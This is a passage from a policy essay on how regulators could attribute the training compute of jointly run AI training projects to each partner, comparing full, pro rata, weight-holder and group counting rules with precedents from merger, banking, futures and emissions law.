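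A result from the study of bankruptcy suggests that the threshold causes this, rather than proportional division. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) describes a theorem that O'Neill published in 1982 about dividing an estate too small to pay everyone's claims. If creditors receive money in proportion to their claims, nobody gains by splitting one claim into several or by merging claims. O'Neill proved that, given a few other basic conditions, only the proportional rule has this property.

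The same is true of pro rata compute. If A split into two equal companies, its total of 1.14 would be divided into 0.57 for each, and the regulator would compare each company with the threshold separately. A threshold for the model itself, like those in EU law, avoids the problem because it applies to the whole run.

A regulator can stop A from splitting itself in this way by counting related companies as one. The European Commission's *User guide to the SME Definition* (2020), which explains who qualifies for support as a small or medium-sized enterprise, does this with investors. In one example, three investors each own 20% of a firm. Because one controls another, which controls the third, the guide treats them as a group that owns 60%. A similar rule for compute would group artificial partners together, but not independent ones.

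Designers of data markets face a related conflict. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) describes two sellers who offer identical data and each receive half of the revenue. The split follows the Shapley value, a standard method that pays for each item according to its average contribution across all possible combinations. If one seller offers a second copy of the same data, that seller's payment rises to two-thirds of the revenue, although the buyer gains nothing. The paper proves that when a market cannot identify its sellers, no division can both pay out exactly the available revenue and prevent sellers from gaining by copying. It therefore proposes reducing payments for similar data, which makes the payments add up to less than the revenue. Credits under the full count also fail to match the actual total, but they exceed it.

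### What each rule gives up

The full count assigns all of a run's compute to every partner, however many there are, so it meets the requirements of equal treatment and no escape. But adding up the partners' totals overstates the compute used, and the error grows with each additional partner.

The pro rata count adds up and treats equal partners equally, but it allows escape.

Counting by weight holder produces counts that add up to the run's total compute, and the holder of a model above the threshold is always in the tier. However, the rule does not guarantee equal treatment. If two companies each supplied half the chips and half the engineers, the whole run would count toward whichever one kept the model. Keeping the model arguably makes their parts different, but if both companies keep a copy, their parts are identical and the rule as defined does not determine how to count the run. The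 regulator would have to count it twice, split it or choose one of the companies.

Treating the group as a party seems to avoid the conflict, because the proof assumes that the compute goes to the partners, whereas this rule assigns it to the group. The totals add up, the members are treated alike, and the group is in the tier however many members it has. However, the partners' own totals omit 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and all of the partners fall outside the tier.

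Under the group rule, partners can also escape the tier by forming new groups instead of adding members. If the four organisations carry out two runs of 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP each and set up a separate group for each run, neither group is in the tier. Under the full count, the two runs would add 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP to every partner's total.

### A new group has no history

The difficulty is greater when a tier depends on past use. A newly formed group has a total of zero, however much training its members have done. If a cloud provider based this year's checks on last year's compute, the group would get the lightest checks just as it asked for chips for its first large run.

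US merger law offers a parallel. A lawyer described, in a letter to staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), when a newly formed company could make an acquisition without falling under the merger notification law. The company had to be its own ultimate parent, meaning that nobody controlled it, and it had to have no balance sheet and no obligation to prepare one. Its sales and assets each had to be below $10 million, but the money it was about to spend on the purchase did not count towards its assets, so a new company with a very large sum to spend could still count as small.

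The European Commission's guide for small businesses has a different rule for new firms. A firm that has no approved accounts yet must make a good-faith estimate in the form of a business plan. A cloud provider could likewise ask a new group how much compute it plans to use. That would work for a single large run, but to find out whether the same members had formed a different group the year before, the provider would also have to ask who the members are and keep a record of them.

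### Mixing the rules

A regulator can combine these rules. US election law combines two of them when a partnership donates to a candidate. According to the Federal Election Commission's guidance *Partnership and LLC contributions*, the whole donation counts toward the partnership's limit, and each partner's portion also counts toward that partner's own limit. If a partnership gives $1,000 and divides it according to profits, a partner who receives 30% of the profits has $300 counted toward their limit.

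In the example, this approach would give the group 1.6 and the members their pro rata totals of 1.14, 0.68, 1.22 and 0.16. The group, A and C would be in the tier, but B would still be outside it despite holding the model. Adding partners would not take the group out of the tier, and the members' shares would stay on record after the group dissolved. The totals would add up to 4.8 because the joint run would count twice. The excess would always be one extra copy of the run, whereas under the full count it grows with every partner.

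Another possibility is a rule somewhere between the full count and the pro rata count. Egghe and Rousseau analyse a formula for research credit that would do this:

fraction = share^(1/k)

When k is 1, the fraction equals the share, as in the pro rata count. As k increases, the fraction approaches 1 for every participant, as in the full count. When k is 2, the fraction is the square root of the share, and the totals in the example would be about 1.51 for A, 1.08 for B, 1.62 for C and 0.51 for D, which puts everyone except D in the tier.

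This makes escape harder but does not prevent it. A run ten times the threshold would need 100 equal partners to escape, instead of ten. The totals still do not add up, and it is hard to say what they measure, so a company could reasonably ask why 10% of a run should count as 32%.

Ignoring small shares would make the tier easier to avoid. The European Commission's small-business guide generally ignores a related firm's figures when the ownership stake is below 25%, adds them in proportion to the stake between 25% and 50%, and adds them in full above 50%. If a regulator used the same bands for shares of a joint run, C's and D's contributions would count as zero, and only A would be in the tier. Five partners with 20% each could carry out a run of any size without adding any compute to their totals.

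## Counting the whole run toward every participant

Counting the whole run toward every participant includes the same computation in several totals, so any defence of this method has to start from the purpose of the checks. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) want cloud companies to identify every customer whose project is about to cross a compute threshold. Governments would then learn who is working at the frontier, get some warning of sudden advances, and could deny large amounts of compute to organisations under export restrictions.

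Neither Egan and Heim nor *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* discusses projects with several independent participants or argues for or against a full count. The wording of some American laws may come close to a full count. The argument below uses Egan and Heim's reasons for checking customers, but the steps about joint runs are not theirs.

### The argument in four steps

1. Compute-based checks exist to find everyone who may come away from a training run with a dangerous model, or with the ability to make one.
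2. Each participant in a joint run may come away with one or the other.
3. A model is no less capable because several organisations shared its cost.
4. Each participant should therefore face the checks it would face if it had done the run alone.

The third step is the safest. Capability depends on the operations that went into the model, whoever paid for them.

Egan and Heim's proposal gives some support to the first step, because it looks past the account holder. The provider would identify the customer's beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it) and look into anyone to whom the customer sublets the compute. It might also have to report a customer whose funding is unclear. However, the scheme does not keep a separate compute total for each beneficial owner. Someone could accept the first step and still think it enough to list the participants in the account holder's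 file. The full count goes further, because the run would stay in each participant's total when that participant moved to another cloud provider.

Most of the disagreement is likely to be about the second step, since participants come away with very different things.

### A payer, a host and a programmer

Suppose three partners carry out a run above the threshold. One only pays, another only lends its machines, and the third writes and runs the training code.

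The payer may gain nothing from the run. A foundation that makes a grant, for example, is no better at training models afterwards. But if its contract entitles it to a copy of the weights, it has the whole model, and the second step holds however little it paid. Publishing the weights doesn't strengthen the case for counting the payer, because then everybody has the model, including people who had no part in the run.

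It is harder to decide whether the run should count toward the host. The host's staff may be able to copy the weights from its machines, and they may learn how to keep thousands of chips working together, as the Swiss supercomputing centre's engineers did with Apertus. But an ordinary cloud provider is about as able to copy its customers' models, unless the customers use what Egan and Heim call "confidential compute", which makes it technically impossible for the provider to see their data. If being able to copy the weights were enough, a cloud company's total would include every model trained by customers without this protection. A regulator therefore needs a further reason to count the run toward a host, such as the host having a right to the weights or helping with the training.

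The programmer fits the second step best. Even without the weights, it knows which data and settings worked and what went wrong, so it could repeat the run on other chips. It would have to rent those chips, and a run as large as the first would put it in the stricter tier on its own account. But the next run could be smaller. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have about the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months. At that rate, the programmer could match a run of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP nine months later with 0.8 × 10^26. That is below a threshold of 10^26, so the earlier run would be the only warning.

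The conclusion is still too broad for some partners. A company that trains a model alone ends up with the weights, the skill and access to enough chips, while the programmer may have only the skill. A partner with a copy of the weights is in the same position as a solo developer for that model. The argument supports counting the whole run toward partners that hold the weights or helped to carry out the training, but gives little reason to count it toward those that only paid for or hosted the run.

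### Inflated totals

Counting the whole run toward every participant inflates any sum of the parties' totals. BLOOM, for example, took 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and its volunteers came from some 250 institutions. If the whole run counted toward each institution, their combined total would rise by about 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP, almost the American threshold of 10^26.

The reply is to keep one record of each party's count, for comparison with the threshold, and another of total compute, in which each run appears once. BLOOM would add 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP to the total and the same amount to each participating institution's count. Each institution would remain far below a tier that starts at 10^26 FLOP, because reaching it would take more than 250 such runs in the counting period.

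Separate records do not fix a related problem within a single party's total. Suppose a university contributes 1% to each of five unrelated runs of 0.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Its full count is 1.5 × 10^26, so it enters the stricter tier, although it supplied only 0.015 × 10^26 and none of the five models is near the threshold. The argument from dangerous models cannot justify this. It supports a narrower rule, under which a party enters the tier if it took part in any single run above the threshold.

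Egan and Heim's trigger is close to this narrower rule, because they would apply the checks to projects about to cross the threshold. In the example with organisations A to D, the narrower rule gives the same result as the full count, since the joint run is above the threshold by itself. However, parties could evade the rule by splitting one project into several smaller runs (structuring), so the regulator would have to treat linked runs as one.

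### Small contributors and universities

The high cost of large runs normally keeps universities and small companies below compute thresholds, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists as an advantage. Counting the whole run toward every participant removes this protection, because a university that lends two engineers to a very large run could enter the same tier as the company that paid for it.

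The paperwork may be fairly light. Egan and Heim suggest asking a customer for proof of incorporation, the names of its directors, identity details for its owners and key staff, and a broad statement of what the compute is for. They expect most organisations to already have the identity information ready for their banks. The greater burden is probably that the university's later cloud work would also fall under the stricter tier, even if it were unrelated to the joint run.

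A regulator could reduce the burden by ignoring any participant that supplied less than a minimum share of the compute, say 5%. This is simple, but like the small-business bands it fails once there are enough partners, since 21 equal partners would each fall below 5%. A minimum in FLOP is harder to get around. If the regulator ignored contributions below 10^24 FLOP, a run of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP would need more than 160 partners for all of them to be exempt. Both versions exempt a partner that does the programming but supplies no chips, even though it may be the partner most able to train another such model.

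A test of material role would count the run toward anyone who helped direct or carry out the training, or who had access to weights that were not public. This would include the programmer. For BLOOM, it would probably include Hugging Face and the computing centre IDRIS, and exclude a university whose linguist had checked a dataset. It would not cover a funder that obtained the weights later, unless the test continued to apply after the run ended. It would also give partners a reason to describe their decisions as advice.

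The word "material" would cause arguments too. The FTC's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* (1978) describes a similar problem in the agency's merger rules. An early draft covered anyone with working control of a company, by whatever means. It drew about 25 comments, mostly critical. Some commenters objected that reasonable people could disagree about who had control, and that a mistake could cost up to $10,000 a day in penalties. The FTC replaced this test with a contractual power to appoint most of the directors, and accepted that the rules would reach fewer companies. A material-role test would need equally plain facts, such as a copy of the weights, permission to change the training code, or authority to stop the run.

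The two tests work better together. Egan and Heim quote a definition of beneficial owner that covers anyone with at least 25% of a company and anyone with substantial control, whatever their stake. A version for compute could count the run toward every partner that supplied at least 25% of the compute or had a material role. The run would not count toward any of five passive hosts that supplied 20% each, but it would always count toward at least one partner, because somebody has to carry out the training, which is a material role.

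An academic exemption would be the easiest option for universities but would leave the largest gap in coverage. If a run organised like Apertus exceeded the threshold, the exemption would cover EPFL and ETH Zurich, the two organisations that knew most about building the model. A company could also exploit the exemption by putting a university in formal charge of a run. Limiting the exemption to universities that had no part in the training and no early access to the weights would solve this, but a material-role test would not count the run toward those universities anyway.

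### Joint bank accounts

American banks have to report cash transactions by or for the same person that total more than $10,000 in one business day. Under guidance from FinCEN (2019), the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, if John Smith deposits $12,000 in cash into an account he shares with Jane Smith, the bank lists both of them, each with the full $12,000. FinCEN presumes that the deposit is for all the account holders because they all have potential access to the balance.

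This does not double-count the $12,000, because a different part of the form records the cash itself, by type of transaction. The amounts beside people's names therefore don't have to add up to the money deposited. Keeping each party's count separate from the statistics on total compute would prevent double-counting in the same way.

The reasoning about access applies well to model weights, perhaps better than it does to money. If John withdraws the whole balance, Jane has nothing left to withdraw, but every partner with access to the weights can take a complete copy. FinCEN treats withdrawals differently for a related reason. When John takes out $12,000, the bank has to list Jane only if it knows that he was acting for her as well. A partner that paid for a run but has no access to the weights is more like Jane after the withdrawal, so the presumption is no reason to count the run toward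 that partner.

The consequences are also lighter for bank customers. The bank fills in the report, the other account holder doesn't have to do anything, and the total resets the next business day. A university with a joint run in its annual total could face closer checks for months. The precedent therefore supports recording the whole run against each partner more strongly than it supports putting each partner in a stricter tier.

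### Companies with two parents

US merger law comes closer, because whether a company must notify the authorities of an acquisition depends partly on its size, which includes everything under the same ultimate parent. Under the FTC's rules, if P and Q each hold half the votes in R, both are ultimate parents of R, and R belongs to each of them. The rule for calculating size, quoted in a 1985 letter to FTC staff, adds the sales and assets of every company that belongs to a parent, with no reduction for the other parent's half.

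Suppose P and Q each have annual sales of $70 million and R has $40 million. Each parent's total, including all of R's sales, is $110 million, above the $100 million threshold in the original law. If each counted only half of R's sales, both would have $90 million and fall below it.

Several commenters wanted control to require a holding of more than 50%, which would have left a venture split 50-50 with no parent. The FTC answered in 1978 that such a company should belong to both holders rather than neither, since either may exercise control. This reasoning directly supports counting the whole of a joint run toward each of two equal partners.

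The rules also address some practical problems. A 1987 letter quotes the FTC's explanation that a parent must not count the same assets twice within its own total. In the same way, if a company and its subsidiary both took part in a run, the parent's total should include that run once. CustomsMobile's *Corporations or unincorporated entities at time of formation* reproduces the rule for new ventures, under which two large companies that set one up with equal shares must both notify, but the venture need not. This avoids the problem of a new group that starts from zero, because the duty falls on organisations with a history.

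In 2008 a lawyer asked FTC staff whether one half-owner of a venture had to file when the other sold its stake, even though the first had no part in the deal. Staff replied that it technically did, but that the venture could file once for both, so there was "no real burden". The partners in a joint run could likewise prepare one file for all their cloud providers.

The precedent stops working when there are more partners. A 30% holding does not give control, and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, still puts the threshold at 50%. With three equal owners, none has control through its shares, and unless a contract lets one of them appoint half the directors, no owner's total includes the venture's sales. Of the four organisations in the example, even A, with 40% of the compute, would be below the threshold. Many training runs also have no shares or directors to apply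 the test to.

The rules exclude governments and their agencies, except corporations engaged in commerce, so they would not have applied to the French state as BLOOM's funder. They can apply to universities, though. In one of the FTC's examples, a non-profit university and a charitable foundation set up a hospital and split its surplus equally, and each counts as controlling it.

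## Splitting the compute by each party's share

Under a pro rata count, a partner's total rises in proportion to its contribution, with no jump like the one at 50% in the merger rules.

Splitting the compute by share counts each FLOP only once and ties each party's burden of checks to what it contributed, so small partners have little reason to worry. A university that supplied 1% of a run of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP would add 1.6 × 10^24 to its total, or 1.6% of a threshold of 10^26. Under the full count, its lawyers might advise it to stay out of the project, though how often that would happen is uncertain.

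The burden follows contribution only loosely, though, because a tier's checks apply either in full or not at all. A party with a total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP faces the same checks as one with 5 × 10^26, and a party just below the threshold faces none of them. Splitting compute by share makes the burden proportionate only when the burden can vary continuously, as a fee can.

### What the share measures

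Each party's share could depend on how much money it paid, how many chip-hours it supplied or how much of the finished model it owns, or the parties could split the compute equally.

Chip-hours are the closest to FLOP, but they need a correction for speed. At peak, Nvidia's B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100. If one partner supplies 1,000 H100-hours and another supplies 1,000 B200-hours, each has half the chip-hours, but the first has done less than a third of the arithmetic (assuming equal utilisation). The rule also has to credit rented chips to whoever rented them, not to the cloud company.

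Some of the work may never enter the model, as happened with surplus contributors to Covenant-72B. Epoch AI's model database has separate utilisation fields for computation applied to training the model and for everything the hardware did. Shares could be based on either measure, and a contributor whose updates the validator rejected would get a much larger share under the second.

Splitting the compute by each party's financial contribution can cover partners who supply labour or data, provided that somebody puts a price on what they supply. Splitting it by ownership share suits a joint company with shareholders. Splitting it equally requires no measurement, but the regulator still has to decide who the partners are.

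The split of BLOOM's training compute depends heavily on how shares are measured. A count by chip-hours attributes all 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP of the main run to the French public bodies that supplied the machine. It attributes none to Hugging Face, because its storage and development compute were not part of that run.

Splitting the compute by money gives almost the same answer if only computing costs count. But other organisations supplied most of the labour, and much of it was paid. Le Scao and colleagues report that the Dutch Research Council financed one contributor's work and that the French research agency ANR funded several others, some through an institute. No total for these costs has been published. If 350 people each worked for a month at a cost of $10,000 per person, their labour would cost $3.5 million, the midpoint of the $2–5 million estimate for the computing. Computing would then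 account for half the money, and the French state's share would fall to about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, plus a share for the French researchers it also paid. With the same labour cost, the low and high estimates for computing would put its share of the money at 36% and 59%.

The compute cannot be split by ownership, because BigScience published the weights and no partner held a percentage of the model. An equal split depends on who counts as a partner. Each partner gets a third if the partners were the three organisations in the founding talks (Hugging Face, GENCI and IDRIS), or 0.4% if they were the roughly 250 institutions that the volunteers came from.

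The table gives the results in units of 10^23 FLOP. The last row counts GENCI and IDRIS as two of the 250 institutions.

| Basis of the share | GENCI and IDRIS together | Hugging Face | Another institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours in the main run | 3.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Money, computing only | Close to 3.9 | Small | 0 |
| Money, with labour at $3.5 million | About 2 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ownership of the model | No answer | No answer | No answer |
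| Equal parts, three founders | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Equal parts, 250 institutions | 0.03 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

The public bodies' share ranges from 0.8% of the run to all of it, depending on the basis. Better measurement would narrow the estimate in the row that includes labour, but would not help choose between the rows. A regulator would have to fix the basis in advance, because partners who could choose it afterwards would pick whichever kept them out of the tier. Somebody would also have to be able to verify the shares.

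### Bills, budgets and statistics

For some purposes, the basis for the split is fairly obvious. A computing centre that bills several partners for one run can charge by the chip-hour. A government with a national compute budget needs each operation to be counted once, so if French organisations supply 60% of a run's compute and Swiss organisations supply 40%, each country should record only its own share. Fees can also be set by share, and New York's AI law includes a pro rata charge on developers.

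Shares seem equally well suited to statistics, but the main sources on AI models do not divide compute this way. Epoch AI lists every organisation that created a model and each organisation's associated countries, using the label "Multinational" for organisations associated with several. It records one compute figure for the whole model and has no field for each organisation's share. Anyone using the database to compare organisations' training compute would therefore first have to choose how to count jointly created models.

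Epoch AI classifies models by sector according to their authors' affiliations. It counts a model as an industry-academia collaboration if at least 30% of its authors come from industry and at least 30% from academia. Author shares would be a poor way to divide compute, since an author who wrote the evaluation section counts as much as one who arranged the supercomputer.

Stanford HAI's AI Index takes its model data from Epoch AI and uses a full count by country. Publishing statistics often use fractional counting, which is equivalent to a pro rata count. Switching between full and fractional counting can reverse a ranking. For example, if country X publishes ten papers alone, and country Y publishes four alone and eight with one foreign partner each, Y leads 12 to 10 under full counting. Under fractional counting, Y gets half a paper for each collaboration, so X leads 10 to 8.

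A reversal like that could not have happened at the top of the AI Index's country chart for 2025, which gives the United States 50 notable models, China 30 and five other places a combined nine. Even if all nine were joint projects with the United States and none involved China, splitting them equally would reduce the American total to 45.5, still well ahead of China's. Rankings by compute would be more sensitive to the split, because one very large joint run can outweigh many small models.

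### A model cannot be divided

For a safety check, a pro rata total can misstate what a party gained from a joint run. In the example with four organisations, the run adds 0.16 × 10^26 FLOP to D's total. If D receives a copy of the weights, it has a model trained with ten times that much compute. If it receives no copy and took no part in the programming, it may have gained nothing.

For partners that own or rent chips, the share may still measure what each could do alone. If D can supply 0.16 × 10^26 FLOP to a joint project, it can presumably supply the same amount to a project of its own, and a regulator has good reason to worry more about A, which supplied 0.64 × 10^26 FLOP. A pro rata total might therefore be useful even when nobody needs to add the totals together.

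But a party's share is a poor measure of its capacity. If A supplied its part over three months, the same chips could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, more than enough to cross the threshold alone. A may also own other chips that it kept for different work. The share can also overstate capacity. BigScience used a large grant of computer time for BLOOM and could not have repeated the run without another grant. A regulator would learn more about what an organisation could train by asking how many chips it controls and for how long.

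The share also leaves out skill. A partner that only wrote the training code has a share of zero when measured by chip-hours, although it might be the only one that could run the project again.

### Emissions from joint ventures

Companies have long faced a similar choice in reporting greenhouse gas emissions. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a partnership of businesses, governments and other organisations, publishes widely used standards for these reports. Its *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025), a progress report on an update, quotes the current rules from 2004, which let a company choose between the equity and control approaches described in the EPA's guidance. A company that chooses the control approach also chooses between financial and operational control.

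The equity approach assigns emissions according to each owner's rights to the risks and rewards of an operation, while the control approach assigns them all to the owner with the power to run it. Suppose a joint venture emits 100,000 tonnes a year, and P owns 60% and controls it while Q owns 40%. By equity, P reports 60,000 tonnes and Q reports 40,000. By control, P reports all 100,000. The reports add up to the correct total under either method, but only if both owners use the same one. If P reports by control and Q by equity, their reports total 140,000 tonnes. If P reports by equity and Q by control, 40,000 tonnes go unreported. A compute rule that let each partner choose its own method would allow the same double counting and omissions.

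The working group on the update wants to drop the equity approach. Only 2% of the companies that publicly disclosed emissions through the reporting organisation CDP in 2023 used it, and the group expects that dropping it would make reports simpler and easier to compare. A company would still report its equity share of emissions from investments outside its financial control, but under indirect emissions. For a partly owned business that it controls, it would report all the emissions and should show the other owners' share separately.

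GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a working group meeting on 16 July 2026 at which staff described a proposal to recommend financial control while keeping operational control as an option. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026) schedules public consultation for the second quarter of 2027 and publication of the updated standard for the end of 2028. Until then, companies can report by equity share.

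The group's reasons are about convenience and comparability, so they don't show that shares are unfair or inaccurate. But they suggest that a pro rata method can be sound in principle and still be used by few, even for something as easy to divide as emissions. The separate line for other owners is worth copying. A regulator could count a whole run toward the partner in control and record each partner's share beside it for the statistics.

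### Insured bank accounts

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) protects depositors when American banks fail. Under the FDIC's *Joint Accounts* (2024), each co-owner is insured for up to $250,000 for their combined interests in all joint accounts at one bank. The FDIC assumes that the co-owners have equal interests unless the bank's records clearly show otherwise.

If John and Jane Smith have $600,000 in their only joint account, each has a share of $300,000. The FDIC insures $250,000 of each share, or $500,000 in total. If the bank's records show that John owns three-quarters of the money, his share is $450,000 and Jane's is $150,000. The FDIC then insures $250,000 for him and $150,000 for her, or $400,000 in total.

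FinCEN's rule lists a full cash deposit against both Smiths because FinCEN wants to know who might be moving the money. The FDIC splits the balance because it has to work out how much to pay each person, and the federal regulations in eCFR base insurance coverage on ownership rights. Splitting the balance also keeps the FDIC from insuring the same dollar twice.

Splitting compute fees equally unless the records show different shares would be a practical default. Every partner would have a figure even when the contract doesn't specify one, and a partner that thought its figure was too high could produce the records. Under a 1998 FDIC rule, when an agent deposits money for somebody else, the insurance passes through to the actual owner. Similarly, when a coordinator rents chips for a consortium, the compute could be attributed to the partners.

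Using the FDIC's method for safety checks would let parties keep a large training run out of the stricter tier by adding partners. The FDIC insures only half of a $1 million joint account with two equal co-owners, but all of it with four. This is acceptable for deposit insurance, which exists to protect each co-owner as a saver.

### Limits on futures positions

The closest precedent for a safety threshold comes from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which limits how many speculative contracts one trader may hold in certain agricultural commodities. The limits are meant to prevent unduly large positions, so the CFTC has to decide whose total includes contracts held by a partly owned company. The CFTC's *Aggregation of Positions* (2016) explains its choice in detail.

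Unless an exemption applies, a trader must add to its total all the positions of any company in which it owns at least 10%, and any positions whose trading it controls. If a trader owns 30% of a company with 1,000 contracts, its total rises by 1,000. Several commenters wanted it to rise by 300 instead. They argued that pro rata totals would reflect what traders owned, avoid restricting them unnecessarily and make accidental breaches less likely. To ease the administrative work, they suggested that the agency take the percentages from forms that owners already filed, and that owners report any changes promptly.

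The CFTC considered this approach but did not adopt it. It accepted that the idea had "theoretical merits" but said that no commenter had explained how it would work in practice. Ownership percentages change when companies buy back shares, issue new ones or merge, so owners might have to recalculate their totals every day. When it proposed the rule, the agency had also argued that someone with a significant stake may be able to influence all of a company's trading decisions, not just a percentage of them.

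The practical objection is weaker for compute, because the number of chip-hours each partner supplied does not change after a run has finished. However, the CFTC also doubted that anyone could specify a broadly applicable way to calculate ownership and allocate positions, and the BLOOM figures suggest that compute has the same problem. The argument about influence applies well to compute, because a partner that can change the training code affects the whole model, whatever percentage of the chips it supplied.

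Under an exception to the 10% rule, an owner can leave out a company's positions by filing a notice that the two trade independently. Among other conditions, neither may know the other's trading decisions, and they must have separately developed trading systems. A similar exemption for compute could cover a funder with no access to the code or the weights.

The CFTC does count by share in one situation, when someone invests in several funds with substantially identical trading strategies. That person must add up their own portions of the funds' positions, however small. One commenter feared that a person with $10,000 in each of two $1 billion index funds would have to count everything the funds held. The CFTC replied that the person would count only the two stakes, worth $20,000 together. This requirement is meant to stop traders from hiding a large position by dividing it among funds. CFTC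 staff have since temporarily suspended enforcement of parts of the aggregation rule, including some duties concerning identical strategies. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Extends No Action Relief on Certain Position Aggregation Requirements* reports that they extended this relief after a June 2025 request from industry groups.

A compute rule could similarly distinguish influence from passive investment. In the four-partner example, a passive funder with a 10% share would add 0.16 × 10^26 FLOP to its total, while a partner that directed the training would add all 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, even if it supplied none of the chips.

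## Assigning the run to the holder of the weights, a coordinator or the group

A regulator could extend the distinction between influence and passive investment by counting the whole run toward one party. That party might be whoever controls the finished model, a coordinator acting for the partners, or the group itself.

The case for choosing whoever controls the model is short:

1. A trained model does harm only when somebody runs it, alters it or releases it.
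2. Only a party that controls the weights can do these things or prevent them.
3. The run should therefore count toward that party.

Security researchers have made the underlying point about weights, though nobody seems to have applied it to compute totals. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a report on how the US government could handle AI threats, quotes researchers who see weights as the product of everything costly in training, including compute, data and algorithmic improvements. These researchers write that someone who acquires the weights could, in some cases, use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

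The argument covers only the model that already exists, so a regulator worried about know-how would also need a rule for partners that left without the weights but know how to train the next model. The argument also depends on what "control" means.

### Three meanings of control

A party can control a model's weights by holding a usable copy, by having the right to decide on the model's use and release, or by having legal title (owning whatever property rights exist in the weights). A company that trains a model on its own machines usually has all three, but commercial arrangements often divide them among different parties.

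Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, sells access to models from many developers. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Amazon runs these models in accounts that the developers cannot access. Amazon therefore has a working copy of each model, but the developer presumably still owns the model and agreed to the terms on which Amazon may offer it.

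Apple's most capable server model runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) reports that Apple required a setup in which the chips could not read the contents of its servers. Apple writes in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it keeps complete control over the software wherever the machines are. These protections are mainly for users' data. If they also cover the weights, Google hosts a copy that it cannot use. Google also helped create Apple's models, which draw on the technology behind Gemini. A rule based on taking part in development might therefore count Google where a rule based on the weights would not.

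OpenAI presumably has title to its models, but Microsoft also has rights to use them. Microsoft (2025) announced that it would have rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including the weights and the code for running and fine-tuning them. At the time, Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI. The agreement also allowed OpenAI to publish the weights of models that meet certain capability criteria, which implies that OpenAI was not free to publish the weights of any model it chose.

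Legal title is the least useful of the three for a safety rule, because an owner with no copy of the model and no say over its use can do little except sue. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also disregards ownership when it decides who is responsible for personal data. Its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, a 2024 consultation paper, states that intellectual property law does not influence who has that responsibility.

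The choice between the other two depends on the purpose of the check. Anyone with a usable copy can misuse the model, whatever the contract allows, so a check against misuse should be based on who has one. A regulator that wants to hold somebody responsible for a release should find out who has the right to decide on it.

### Shared, hosted and published weights

If every partner keeps a copy of the weights, assigning the run to whoever holds a copy no longer picks out one party. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies train a frontier model together with companies. One option is to transfer the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which could fine-tune the model and sell access to it. Each licensee could then run and alter the model, so the argument for assigning the run to the holder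 of the weights applies to all of them. If all four organisations in the running example kept copies, their totals would be the same as under the full count. A regulator that looked only at who decides on release might find just the project's governing body and overlook every licensee.

When weights are stored on a cloud provider's machines, a practical test is whether the provider may use the model for its own purposes. An ordinary hosting contract does not allow this, so the run would count toward the customer. A provider that had a licence to do so would count as a holder, even if the weights had never left its premises. The European Commission similarly treats control over the weights as a possible factor in deciding who modified a model.

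Partners can also share control of the model so that none of them can use it alone. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) gives one reason, which is that organisations that pooled data, chips or researchers may want to ensure they share the profits. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes several ways to set this up. Each partner could hold a different part of the weights, or the partners could encrypt the model so that reading its results requires every partner's key. Encrypted methods were about a hundred times slower than normal computation at the time.

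If using or releasing the model requires every partner's consent, any partner can block either step, but none can take it alone. The argument for assigning the run to the holder of the weights does not distinguish between the power to block and the power to act. Counting the run toward every partner would overstate what each can do, and counting it toward none would leave a very large run out of every total. Only the group controls the model, which is a reason to count the run toward the group.

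Under some voting rules, the countries that can authorize a release of the weights may differ from those that can decrypt them. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a tentative plan for nine founding countries to build highly capable AI together. Each country would receive part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the countries, or six. Releasing the weights would require two-thirds of the votes. The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could block a release alone, but six of the other countries could still decrypt the weights without it.

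Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, give each participant only a block of the model's layers, as Agora does, and try to ensure that nobody ever has them all. A participant might otherwise collect every block over time by leaving and rejoining under new names. To prevent this, participants with neighbouring blocks regularly agree on a random matrix T. One multiplies its outgoing weights V by T, and the other multiplies its incoming weights U by the inverse of T:

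(V × T) × (T⁻¹ × U) = V × U

The two changes cancel out, so the whole model works as before. But a block copied before the changes does not fit a neighbouring block copied afterwards. Long and colleagues made 10,000 such changes to models with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, and the models' predictions stayed almost the same. Repairing a model assembled from mismatched blocks took at least 60% of the text needed to train one from scratch. An earlier paper on the idea, *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), had set a stricter standard, under which extracting the model must take more compute than training a new one.

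Participants who together held every block at the same time could still assemble the model, but Long and colleagues assume that no coalition is big enough to do so. If so, no one holds all the weights, and the regulator would have to assign the run to the group or to whoever operates the system.

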